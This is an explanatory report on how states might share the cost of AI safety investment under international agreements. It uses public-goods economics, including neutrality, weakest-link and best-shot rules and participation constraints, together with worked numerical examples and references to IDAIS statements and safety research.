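# How states could share the burden of AI safety investment under international agreements

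## What is shared, and why states may invest too little

Burden-sharing is how the parties to an agreement divide what they must give up for a common aim. Military allies share the burden of joint defence, and parties to environmental treaties share the burden of cutting pollution. For artificial intelligence (AI), the common aim is to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm across borders, and the burden is whatever states and the companies on their territory give up for that purpose. An agreement can affect both how much states contribute in total and how much each one contributes. It is unclear which of these matters more for the outcome, and the answer affects what a treaty should contain.

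### The states that build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few countries have the chips, money and staff to build them. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China 35. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters, and China 15 per cent. Companies have added a great deal of computing capacity since then, so the exact shares will have changed.

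An AI-developing state is one where companies or laboratories build frontier AI systems. Today, these are mainly the United States and China. Most other states use AI that someone else built, and would still suffer if it went badly wrong. Hopes for any global approach to safety therefore depend on the United States and China, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

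### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a state or its developers devote to making AI less dangerous, and the delay they accept for the same purpose. Some of it goes to research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If a laboratory publishes a new method, developers anywhere can use it. Before a release, staff or outside evaluators test the model by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, such as help with a cyberattack. Security spending keeps thieves and hostile governments from copying the model. A developer can also delay a release or limit it to fewer users while the other work continues. Waiting needs no budget, but the developer gives up revenue and perhaps a lead over its competitors.

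Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economics professor, presented a simple model of this in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. In the model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Mitigation effort, M, can slow the growth of A or add to D, so a postponed release can count as effort just as a research grant does.

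### Why a state may stop too early

In a hypothetical example, two AI-developing states, X and Y, have a list of safety projects that either could fund, ordered from most to least useful. Each project costs 10. Because the results are public, each project lowers expected harm equally in both states.

| Project | Benefit to X | Benefit to Y | Benefit to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 16 | 32 | 10 |
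| Second | 12 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Fourth | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Fifth | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

If X counts only its own benefit, it pays for the first two projects and stops, because the third would cost 10 and bring it 8. With those two funded, the third would bring Y 8 as well, so Y pays for nothing. The two states end up with two projects, but four would be best for the pair, because the third is worth 16 to them together and the fourth 12. Leigh writes this gap as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of mitigation (what one more unit is worth to everyone) exceeds the marginal private benefit (what it is worth to whoever pays). He also counts people not yet born among those who benefit, which widens the gap.

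Y is free riding in the example, because it enjoys the safety that X pays for while contributing less itself. Economists expect free riding wherever a good is public. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as one that is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for the others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A cross-border oil reserve is both, ocean fish stocks are only rivalrous, and a satellite network is only excludable. Their examples of public goods are a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the same tests to AI and finds that nobody has to pay to benefit from a system that operates safely, and that any number of people can benefit.

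The results of safety investment are closer to a public good than the inputs are. Blomquist and colleagues point out that chips, research money and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable. Others can benefit for free mainly from the resulting knowledge and protection. How much they benefit depends on the spillover, the extent to which one state's safety investment also makes another state's AI safer. A published training method can have a large spillover. A test that finds a fault in one company's model does little for a rival's model unless the company shares the test, although it also protects foreigners whom the faulty model might have harmed.

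A smaller spillover narrows the gap between what a state does alone and what would be best for all. Suppose only X can do the work, and only half of each benefit reaches Y. The third project is then worth 8 + 4 = 12 and should still be funded, but the fourth is worth 6 + 3 = 9 and should not. Acting alone, X now funds one project too few instead of two.

States may also invest too little for reasons other than free riding. Exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes, so a funder pays long before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that the benefits of resilience are spread thinly across many parties, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a deployment or pay for standby capacity. States also compete. According to the *International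 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may have to trade off progress in their own AI against safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. Unlike a free rider, which wants to save money while others pay, a competing state may be willing to pay but afraid of falling behind.

States may still spend something on safety out of self-interest alone, as X does when it funds two projects. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do, and Blomquist and colleagues use his term for such cases. A great power with many AI companies might be in that position, and might enforce safety standards at home for its own benefit. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also set off more racing between them.

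### AI safety as a global public good

Researchers were calling AI safety a public good by 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint international safety research project, partly on the ground that AI safety, as a public good, may lack funding by default. The phrase reached a wider audience through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. Their October statement from Oxford described AI safety as a global public good that deserved public and private money (IDAIS, 2023). The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

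A year later, the group used the phrase in the title of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which followed a meeting in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, and the governance scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The scientists argued that AI safety calls for global governance because loss of control over AI, or malicious use of it, could harm all of humanity. They asked states to cooperate on safety and to treat it as separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities.

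The scientists proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, and a rule that developers must make a convincing case that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it. They also proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research, including research on ways for states to check one another's safety claims. They said these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI R&D, with money from many governments and from philanthropists. They gave no formula for dividing the cost.

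Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with other documents from 2024 and found that they used "global public good" to refer to different things. The Venice scientists meant safety measures and verification protocols. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that same September, treats scientific knowledge about AI as the public good, while a Chinese report from a Shanghai conference in July focuses on the capacity to govern AI. A UN advisory body included nearly all of these and added infrastructure for development. Governments could therefore agree that AI safety is a global public good and still disagree about what to fund.

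The same paper raises three difficulties with the idea. The first is that talk of collective responsibility could weaken accountability. A few companies and states create most of the risk and hold most of the means to reduce it, and they could pass part of their duty on to countries that build no frontier AI.

Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. Blomquist and colleagues list some activities that are fairly distinct, such as testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. But alignment research, which aims to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend, overlaps with capability work because it needs an advanced understanding of AI and because a more reliable model is usually more useful. A state may therefore refuse to share a safety method for fear of strengthening a rival. Developers can also present ordinary capability research as a contribution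 to safety, which critics call safety-washing. Any agreement that credits states for their spending would have to guard against this.

The third difficulty is fairness to developing countries. Their governments may see safety requirements as a brake on technology they need for growth, imposed by countries that already have it. Developing countries' similar objection to emissions limits led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. The imbalance may be sharper in AI, because most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries.

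Blomquist and colleagues reason from economic theory and from precedents in climate, health and nuclear safety. Their reasoning gives good grounds to expect underinvestment, but they do not estimate how far any state's spending falls short, and they end with a list of questions for research.

### The size of the effort and its division

The total protection effort is the sum of all states' safety investment. How large it should be and how states divide it are separate questions, as the example of X and Y shows. Four projects cost 40 and bring each state a benefit of 42, whoever pays. The table gives each state's benefit minus its own costs under four arrangements.

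| Arrangement | Projects | X's net gain | Y's net gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, X pays for two | 2 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| X pays for all four | 4 | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Each pays for two | 4 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| X pays for three, Y for one | 4 | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The last three arrangements give the same protection, but they are not equally likely to become a treaty. X would reject an arrangement in which it pays for everything, because it does better with no agreement. Y would reject the even split, because it already gets 28 by free riding and would drop to 22. Only the last arrangement leaves both states better off. So how the states divide a given total can make no difference to the danger and still affect whether they reach that total. This example assumes that the states' efforts add up, which is one of several possible aggregation rules. For some kinds of safety work, the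 weakest effort or the single best one may count for more.

Public proposals often don't clearly separate how much should be spent in total from who should pay. The Oxford target of one third of R&D concerns the total, and IDAIS did not discuss which countries should bear the cost. But a flat rate still implies a division, because the companies with the largest R&D budgets would pay the most. The appropriate total has to be estimated with numerical models, whose results vary widely with their assumptions.

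### Three kinds of treaty term

A harmonised standard is a safety requirement that is the same for every party. A hypothetical clause might read: "Each Party shall require an independent risk assessment before a developer on its territory releases a frontier AI model." Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed such standards, including common safety protocols and mandatory risk assessments before release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The costs still differ between states, because a state with a dozen frontier developers has many assessments to arrange, while signing costs a state with none almost nothing.

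In a mutual safety commitment, each party promises to invest in safety or hold back development if the others do the same. A treaty could include the clause "Each Party shall keep its developers from training models above the agreed size for as long as every other Party does the same." The condition is meant to remove the fear of restraining oneself alone, but it can do so only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. The verification research that the Venice scientists wanted to fund would serve the same purpose.

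Distributional rules settle who pays, who receives transfers and who gets which share of AI's gains. A transfer is a payment, or a grant of technology or access, from one party to another. A distributional clause could read: "The Parties shall finance the Safety Research Fund in proportion to their shares of the world's AI computing power, and the Fund shall give every Party free use of its testing tools." Using Epoch AI's shares for May 2025, the United States would pay about $7.5 billion of a $10 billion fund, China about $1.5 billion, and all other countries together about $1 billion. A formula based on national income would shift much of the American share to countries with large economies and few AI chips. Distributional rules can also give countries a reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlines a joint research project that would make its safety findings public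 but could let member states own commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply.

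## Public-goods theory: when only the total matters

In the standard economic model of a public good, dividing a safety fund's costs by computing power instead of national income often has no effect on how much safety the world gets, because states adjust their other safety spending until the total is back where it was. But this result depends on assumptions about who contributes, what they care about and how their efforts combine, and some kinds of AI safety work don't fit them.

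### The neutrality theorem

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income from one voluntary contributor to another leaves the total supply of a public good unchanged, a result economists call the neutrality theorem. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised the theorem and worked out what happens when a transfer is large enough to change who contributes.

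Suppose again two states, X and Y. Each divides its income between its own consumption, x, and a contribution to safety. G is the sum of the two contributions. Each state's utility, a measure of how well off it is, equals x times G, so it wants some of both. Each state chooses its contribution taking the other's as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither state can gain by changing its contribution alone.

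If a state moves a small unit of income from consumption to safety, it loses G in utility and gains x, so it keeps contributing as long as x is larger than G. With incomes of 60 each, each state consumes 40 and contributes 20. The table shows what happens when the same total income of 120 is divided differently.

| Income of X and Y | X contributes | Y contributes | Total, G | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
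|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 100 and 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

When 10 moves from Y to X, X contributes 10 more and Y contributes 10 less. We would expect the richer state to give more and the poorer one less. But Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) point out in their review of this literature, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, that the two changes, surprisingly, cancel exactly, whatever the contributors' tastes.

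In Warr's proof, a contributor's best level of private consumption can be written in terms of prices and the total supply of the public good, without that contributor's income. Adding up all the budgets then gives one equation that contains total income and total supply but no individual incomes. In the example, each state's private consumption equals G, and the two contributions also add up to G. The total income of 120 is therefore 3G, so G is 40 however the states divide that income.

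The total of 40 is also too low, because each state again counts only its own benefit. The efficient total is 60, at which no change could make one state better off without making the other worse off. If each state contributed 30, each would have a utility of 30 × 60 = 1,800 instead of 1,600.

This gap widens as more states share the good. With ten states, each with an income of 60, voluntary contributions add up to about 55, while the efficient total is 300. Neutrality means only that moving income among the contributors will not correct this shortfall, not that voluntary contributions are enough.

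A richer contributor also ends up no better off than a poorer one with the same preferences. If X has an income of 70 and Y has 50, X gives 43 per cent of its income and Y gives 20 per cent, which leaves them with the same consumption and safety. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) link this to what economists call the exploitation of the rich by the poor, which happens between countries in their model.

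### When a transfer does change the total

In the last row of the table, X spends half of its larger income on safety, which raises the total to 50. Y has only 20 to spend and already benefits from X's spending, so it would like to take money out of the common effort, but it can't contribute less than zero. Warr's neutrality result requires that everyone affected by the transfer was contributing beforehand and that nobody loses more income than they were contributing. In the example, neutrality holds until Y's income falls to 40.

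The more unequal division brings the total closer to the efficient level, but Y's utility drops from 1,600 to 1,000. With more states, a transfer from non-contributors to a contributor can make everyone better off. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler proved this, as Faias and colleagues report. Suppose X has an income of 100 and four other states have 40 each. X contributes 50 and the others contribute nothing. If each of the four gives 5 to X, X then has 120 and contributes 60. Each donor's utility rises from 40 × 50 = 2,000 to 35 × 60 = 2,100, and X gains as well.

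No single state would pay its 5 voluntarily, because the gain depends on the others paying too. Under the same arrangement for AI, countries without frontier developers would also be paying the United States or China to do more safety work. That would strengthen developing countries' objection that the burden is unfair.

The theorem has other conditions that AI-developing states may not meet:

- **Equal costs.** A unit of safety must cost every contributor the same. Suppose it costs Y twice as much as X. With incomes of 54 for X and 66 for Y the total is 29, and if 6 more moves to Y the total falls to 28.
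- **No benefit from giving itself.** The economist James Andreoni studied donors who also enjoy the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. In his model, as Faias and colleagues explain, moving income towards people who care more about the total and less about the act raises supply. A government that funds safety research partly for prestige or to build up its own universities resembles a warm-glow donor.
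- **No influence on prices.** *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if contributors take into account how their giving changes the relative prices of other goods, even when all countries are identical. A household can ignore its effect on prices. The United States can hardly do so when it buys AI chips or hires researchers.
- **Known incomes.** Barbieri and Malueg find that neutrality can fail when contributors do not know one another's incomes. States often keep their AI budgets and computing capacity partly secret.

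Warr's proof covers a single public good, and AI safety consists of several. Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya later showed that neutrality can still hold if some contributors link the goods by funding more than one. For example, X might fund only interpretability, Z only defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Y both. If income moves from X to Z, X spends less on interpretability and Z more on cyber defence. Y can then shift money from cyber defence to interpretability, keeping both totals the same. This requires Y to watch the other two closely and to move its budget freely.

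People's behavior in the laboratory comes fairly close to the prediction. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that unexpectedly redistributed income within groups, making incomes more equal in some cases and less equal in others. The total contribution did not change in either case. Both those who gained income and those who lost it adjusted their contributions less than the theory predicts, so their errors could offset each other. The experiment supports the theorem for small groups with simple incentives, but it is weaker evidence about governments, which set budgets a year or more ahead and answer to domestic interests.

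### Voluntary contributions and binding quotas

The neutrality theorem describes voluntary giving, where every state is free to change its contribution in response to a transfer. A treaty with binding quotas removes that freedom. If X and Y have 60 each, a treaty can fix the total at 60 by requiring 30 from each, or 40 from X and 20 from Y. The uneven quotas leave X with a utility of 1,200, below the 1,600 it gets without a treaty, so the division affects which states would sign.

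Small compulsory contributions may not raise total spending. Suppose X and Y each spend 20 on safety, and a treaty then requires each to pay 10 into a common safety fund. Each can cut its other safety spending by 10, so the total stays at 40. Economists say that the compulsory payment crowds out the voluntary one, and in the simplest model it does so completely. A required payment of 25 each would raise the total to 50, because each state has only 20 of other spending to cut. The Global AI Safety and Verification Funds that the Venice scientists proposed could face the same problem. A government might relabel money it already spends at home as its payment to the fund, unless the agreement also covered domestic spending.

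The Lindahl equilibrium is a classic rule for dividing the cost of a public good. Each party pays according to how much it values an additional unit. In the example, each state contributes half of its income, so the total is always 60. With incomes of 70 and 50, however, the poorer state's utility falls from 1,600, when it contributed little, to 25 × 60 = 1,500. Buchholz and colleagues show that everyone gains from the Lindahl division if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. With incomes of 65 and 55, for instance, both states gain.

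A treaty could also change what an extra contribution costs. If X and Y each agree to reimburse half of whatever the other spends on safety, a unit of safety costs each state half a unit of income, whoever buys it. With incomes of 60 each, both states want a total of 60, which is the efficient level, so the treaty doesn't need to set a quota. Faias and colleagues trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Hal Varian, one of the economists who generalised Warr's theorem. For the scheme to work, the states must be able to audit each other's spending, partly to guard against safety-washing.

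### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far, the states' contributions have been added together. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes two other aggregation rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, and under a best-shot rule, the largest does. Suppose two states make a total effort of 8, split either evenly or unevenly.

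| Rule | Efforts of 4 and 4 | Efforts of 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 4 | 2 |
| Best shot | 4 | 6 |

The outcome is the same in both columns only under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, X's extra effort is wasted as long as Y does less. Under the best-shot rule, dividing the work evenly is a mistake.

Blomquist and colleagues give an AI example of each. They compare joint work on safety assessment standards to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed broad participation from the countries that produced and consumed them. Basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI is a weakest-link good, because one unsafe project can endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematically proving that software behaves as intended) could be a best-shot good, because one successful team is enough and others can copy the result.

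In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian worked out who does the work under each rule. His model was about computer security, but it also fits states. Suppose X values a safe outcome at 20 and pays 2 for each unit of effort, while Y values it at 6 and pays 1. Suppose also that an effort of F gives a probability of safety of 1 − exp(−F), where exp(−F) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power −F. Each additional unit of effort then helps less than the one before.

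If efforts add up, X does all the work because it has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, and Y free-rides. The probability of safety is then 90 per cent. It would be 96 per cent under the best arrangement for the two together, in which Y does all the work because its costs are lower. Varian describes X doing the work as the "wrong" agent exerting the effort. Danger depends only on the total effort in this case, but who does the work still affects how much safety costs. X could solve the problem by paying Y to do the work.

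Under the weakest-link rule, X gains nothing by doing more than Y, and Y is not willing to go beyond a probability of 83 per cent. They may not even get that far, because any equal level of effort up to Y's limit is a possible equilibrium. If Y does nothing, for example, X has no reason to do anything either. An agreement can help them reach the highest equilibrium. To reach the joint optimum of 88 per cent, the agreement would also have to get Y to do more than it wants to, perhaps with money from X.

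Varian considers how safety changes with the number of participants when they are drawn at random from a population with different costs. As the number grows, safety tends to rise under the sum rule, because the group is more likely to include a participant with very low costs. Under the weakest-link rule, safety tends to fall, because the group is more likely to include one with very high costs. So for weakest-link risks, each new state that builds frontier AI could become the weakest link.

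The two rules also require different legal remedies. Varian finds that if efforts add up, it is enough to fine the party with the lowest costs for the harm that a failure does to others. However, the fine must be certain and somebody has to trace the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incentives to invest in safety are weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Under the weakest-link rule, even a certain fine is not enough in general, and Varian recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for a party that falls below it. A harmonised standard in a treaty would work in much the same way, and each state would also know what level of care to expect from the others.

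In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in the laboratory by having participants contribute one after another under the three rules. The theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where cutting one's own effort directly lowers the outcome, and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed both predictions.

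In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the political economist Scott Barrett adds two categories to single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. The first is mutual restraint, where states must refrain from doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. The second is coordination, where they must do the same thing, such as adopting common standards for oil tankers. In his scheme, aggregate efforts need cost sharing, with industrialised countries helping developing ones, and weakest links need universal minimum standards and sometimes money. Mutual restraint needs no financing but is hard to enforce.

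AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applied the scheme to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, and thought one country might pay for the work out of self-interest. It classed the promise not to seize the gains of superintelligence for one country as mutual restraint. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development, and it expected a serious technical effort only if there was no race.

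Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI is a best-shot good in the sense that one laboratory may find it for everyone. But its use is a weakest-link good, because a developer that ignores the method can still cause a catastrophe. An agreement that only funded the discovery would not ensure that developers used it. Barrett's view that restraint needs no financing may also be too simple for AI, because states with many frontier developers give up the most and may want compensation.

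### A case in which the division matters

Even if more effort always helps and no single state is a weak link, the result can depend on where the effort goes. Suppose that X's AI systems are four times as dangerous as Y's, with hazards of 0.8 and 0.2 without safety effort. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

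Safety effort s lowers a state's hazard by the factor exp(−s). One unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of the hazard, and the next removes 63 per cent of what is left. If each state's effort protects only against its own systems, then

total hazard = 0.8 × exp(−s₁) + 0.2 × exp(−s₂),

where s₁ is the effort spent on X's systems and s₂ the effort spent on Y's. Over one unit of time, a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). The total effort in every row of the table is 2.

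| Effort on X's and Y's systems | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 1.69 and 0.31 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.31 | 27% |

The even split leaves X with four times as much remaining hazard as Y, though it looks fair. Another unit of effort would therefore do more good in X. The best split moves effort from Y to X until the remaining hazards are equal, at about 0.15 each. To reach the same probability with an even split, the states would need a total effort of about 2.45, or 22 per cent more.

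If safety knowledge is fully shared, however, each unit of effort protects against both states' systems. The total hazard is then (0.8 + 0.2) × exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the probability of catastrophe is about 13 per cent, however the two states divide the work. In this example, sharing also helps more than the best division of effort does. Without sharing, an even split would need twice the total effort to bring the probability down to 13 per cent.

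Real spillovers probably lie in between. If half of each unit also protects against the other state's systems, an even split gives a probability of 20 per cent. Spending everything on X's systems is the best choice and gives 17 per cent, with Y's systems still receiving some protection through the spillover. The difference between a good and a bad division shrinks as more knowledge is shared, but disappears only when all of it is shared.

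The split in this example is about where the safety work is done, and the money can come from elsewhere. Y could pay for tests of X's models, and the danger would fall by as much as if X had paid. A treaty could therefore direct most of the effort to the most dangerous systems and still divide the bill by income. In practice, the work and the funding are hard to separate, because X may not let outsiders work on its most advanced models, and Y may not want to subsidise a rival's industry.

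The formula adds the two hazards together because a catastrophe caused by either state harms both. Some recent economic models of AI competition make a similar assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one in which two firms face a common disaster hazard. The two-state example leaves out that a state may lose its lead by putting effort into safety.

### Which safety work resembles which case

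| Safety work | Closest case | What mainly determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published research on safety methods | Sum or best shot, with a large spillover | The total, or the strongest team |
| Testing and repairing one developer's models | Separate hazards, with a small spillover | How much effort reaches the most dangerous systems |
| Protecting a dangerous model from theft | Weakest link | The least secure holder of such a model |
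| Holding back training or release | Mutual restraint | Whether every capable developer complies |

Published research comes closest to the case in which only the total matters. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, economists consistently find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets, and most AI safety research is intangible. Who pays for such research then has little effect on how much protection it gives. Researchers in the two main AI-developing states already collaborate to some extent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and remained so in the later years for which they had full data. But most American safety papers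 had no foreign co-authors.

Rivals may still keep safety methods to themselves for fear of strengthening each other. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and improves performance as well as safety. They also warn that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can reveal secret information, and that a partner could hide a backdoor (a concealed way into a system) in jointly built infrastructure.

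Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. They assessed the risks of cooperating but did not measure the benefits, so their ranking does not show where another dollar would reduce danger most. It is still relevant to burden-sharing because a state has less reason to keep its results secret in those two areas, so work that one state pays for is more likely to protect the others.

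The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A safety method that requires detailed knowledge of a frontier model would be harder to share. For such methods, total spending is a poor guide to how safe states are, because much of the work may never reach the systems that need it.

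## Participation theory: how the division decides who signs

No authority can make a state sign a treaty or stop it from leaving one. A government therefore has reason to sign an agreement only if it would be at least as well off in the agreement as without it. This is the participation condition. In the earlier example, only one of the three ways of paying for four safety projects met this condition for both X and Y.

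### Two treaties with the same total

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of safety effort is worth 6 to X and 6 to Y, whichever of them supplies it. Supplying e units costs e²/2 for X and e² for Y, perhaps because Y has fewer safety researchers.

Each unit of effort is worth 6 to each state, so without a treaty each state adds effort until the next unit costs it 6. X supplies 6 units and Y supplies 3. The total of 9 brings each state a benefit of 54, which leaves X with 36 and Y with 45 after the cost of their own efforts. But each unit is worth 12 to the two states together, so an efficient treaty would have each state add effort until the next unit costs it 12. X would then supply 12 units and Y would supply 6.

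| Arrangement | Effort of X and Y | Total | Payoff of X | Payoff of Y | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 6 and 3 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Efficient treaty | 12 and 6 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Harmonised quota | 9 and 9 | 18 | 67.5 | 27 | 94.5 |
| Efficient treaty, Y pays X 13.5 | 12 and 6 | 18 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 108 |

The efficient treaty doubles the total, but Y gets the whole gain. X does twice as much work as before and is no better or worse off, so it has no reason to sign.

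The harmonised quota gives the same protection, and X would accept it. Y would refuse, because its payoff would fall to 27 from the 45 it gets without a treaty, when X supplies twice as much as Y. Y would also refuse any lower quota, because the most it can get when both states supply the same amount is 36, at a quota of 6 each.

A transfer can make either treaty acceptable to both states. Under the efficient treaty, Y has to pay X, and a payment of 13.5 leaves each state 13.5 better off than with no treaty. Under the harmonised quota, X would have to pay Y at least 18 to cover Y's loss.

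The states could also avoid transfers by adjusting the quotas. If X supplies 11 and Y supplies 7, their payoffs are 47.5 and 59, so both gain. The work then costs 109.5 in total instead of 108, but the small increase may be worth accepting for a treaty in which neither government has to send money to a rival.

### Which sharing rules both states would accept

Governments don't know one another's payoffs this precisely, so proposals for sharing costs are usually based on a principle. Under equal effort, every state makes the same effort. Under equal marginal cost, each state adds effort until the next unit would cost the same everywhere, which is the cheapest way to reach a given total. Under ability to pay, states split the bill according to income, and under responsibility for risk, they split it according to how much of the danger each state's developers create.

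To compare the rules, suppose X has 60 per cent of the two states' combined income and its AI systems cause 80 per cent of the danger. Under the last three rules in the table, X supplies 12 and Y supplies 6, and the states divide the bill of 108. The gains are relative to having no treaty.

| Rule | X pays | Y pays | X's gain | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 40.5 | 81 | 31.5 | −18 |
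| Equal marginal cost, no transfer | 72 | 36 | 0 | 27 |
| Ability to pay | 64.8 | 43.2 | 7.2 | 19.8 |
| Responsibility for risk | 86.4 | 21.6 | −14.4 | 41.4 |
| Equal gains | 58.5 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

X will pay up to 72 of the 108, and Y will sign as long as X pays at least 45, so any rule that charges X between 42 and 67 per cent of the bill can work. Dividing the bill by ability to pay works here, but it would fail if X had 75 per cent of the income. Dividing it by computing power could also fail, because at Epoch AI's ratio of about five to one between the United States and China, X would owe 90.

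Supporters of the responsibility rule can object that X's payoff without a treaty is an unfair starting point because it includes the freedom to endanger Y. That may be right, but X can still refuse to sign. The equal-gains rule has a different weakness, which is that it preserves the advantage Y gets from free riding on X, part of Y's payoff of 45 without a treaty.

*Can Equity Enhance Efficiency?* (Carraro, Bosello and colleagues, 2001) found only partial support for the common expectation that a fairer division of the burden would persuade more countries, particularly big emitters, to accept limits on greenhouse gases. A rule can be fair by some reasonable standard and still require a necessary member to pay more than it gains.

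### Uniform or differentiated obligations

A uniform standard is simpler to negotiate because governments have to agree on one requirement instead of one for each country. Inspectors can use the same checklist everywhere, and no state can hold up the talks to win an exemption.

Haggling can be a serious problem when governments know more about their own costs than about each other's. In the example, X would like to overstate its costs to get more than 13.5, and Y would like to do the same to pay less. Either could try to make its claim convincing by holding out. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, Harstad (2007) modelled two countries bargaining with private information. He found that side payments and policies that differ between countries suit local conditions better but create conflict, which causes delay. Under some conditions, he found, requiring a uniform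 policy and prohibiting side payments is more efficient.

Treaties that need everyone's consent can be very hard to pass without side payments. Suppose each country has a 75 per cent chance of gaining from a proposed treaty. The chance that all of them gain is 56 per cent with two countries and only 6 per cent with ten. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) shows that side payments can in principle get any treaty with a positive total gain accepted, since the winners can compensate the losers. The payment could be a trade concession, for example.

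If countries can be paid to join a treaty, they have a reason to appoint reluctant negotiators, because a negotiator who seems to value the treaty less can demand more for agreeing to it. In Harstad's model, every country appoints such a negotiator, and the chance of agreement among n countries falls to 1/n of what it would be with sincere negotiators.

Suppose a treaty is worth 12 to state X and −2 to state Y, minus an uncertain cost to each that is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. Without side payments, both states accept it only 30 per cent of the time. With side payments and reluctant negotiators, they accept it 50 per cent of the time. If the treaty is worth 6 to X and 4 to Y instead, side payments reduce the chance of agreement from 90 to 50 per cent. So side payments are most useful when states' interests differ widely, and they can make agreement less likely when a treaty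 without them would have suited everyone.

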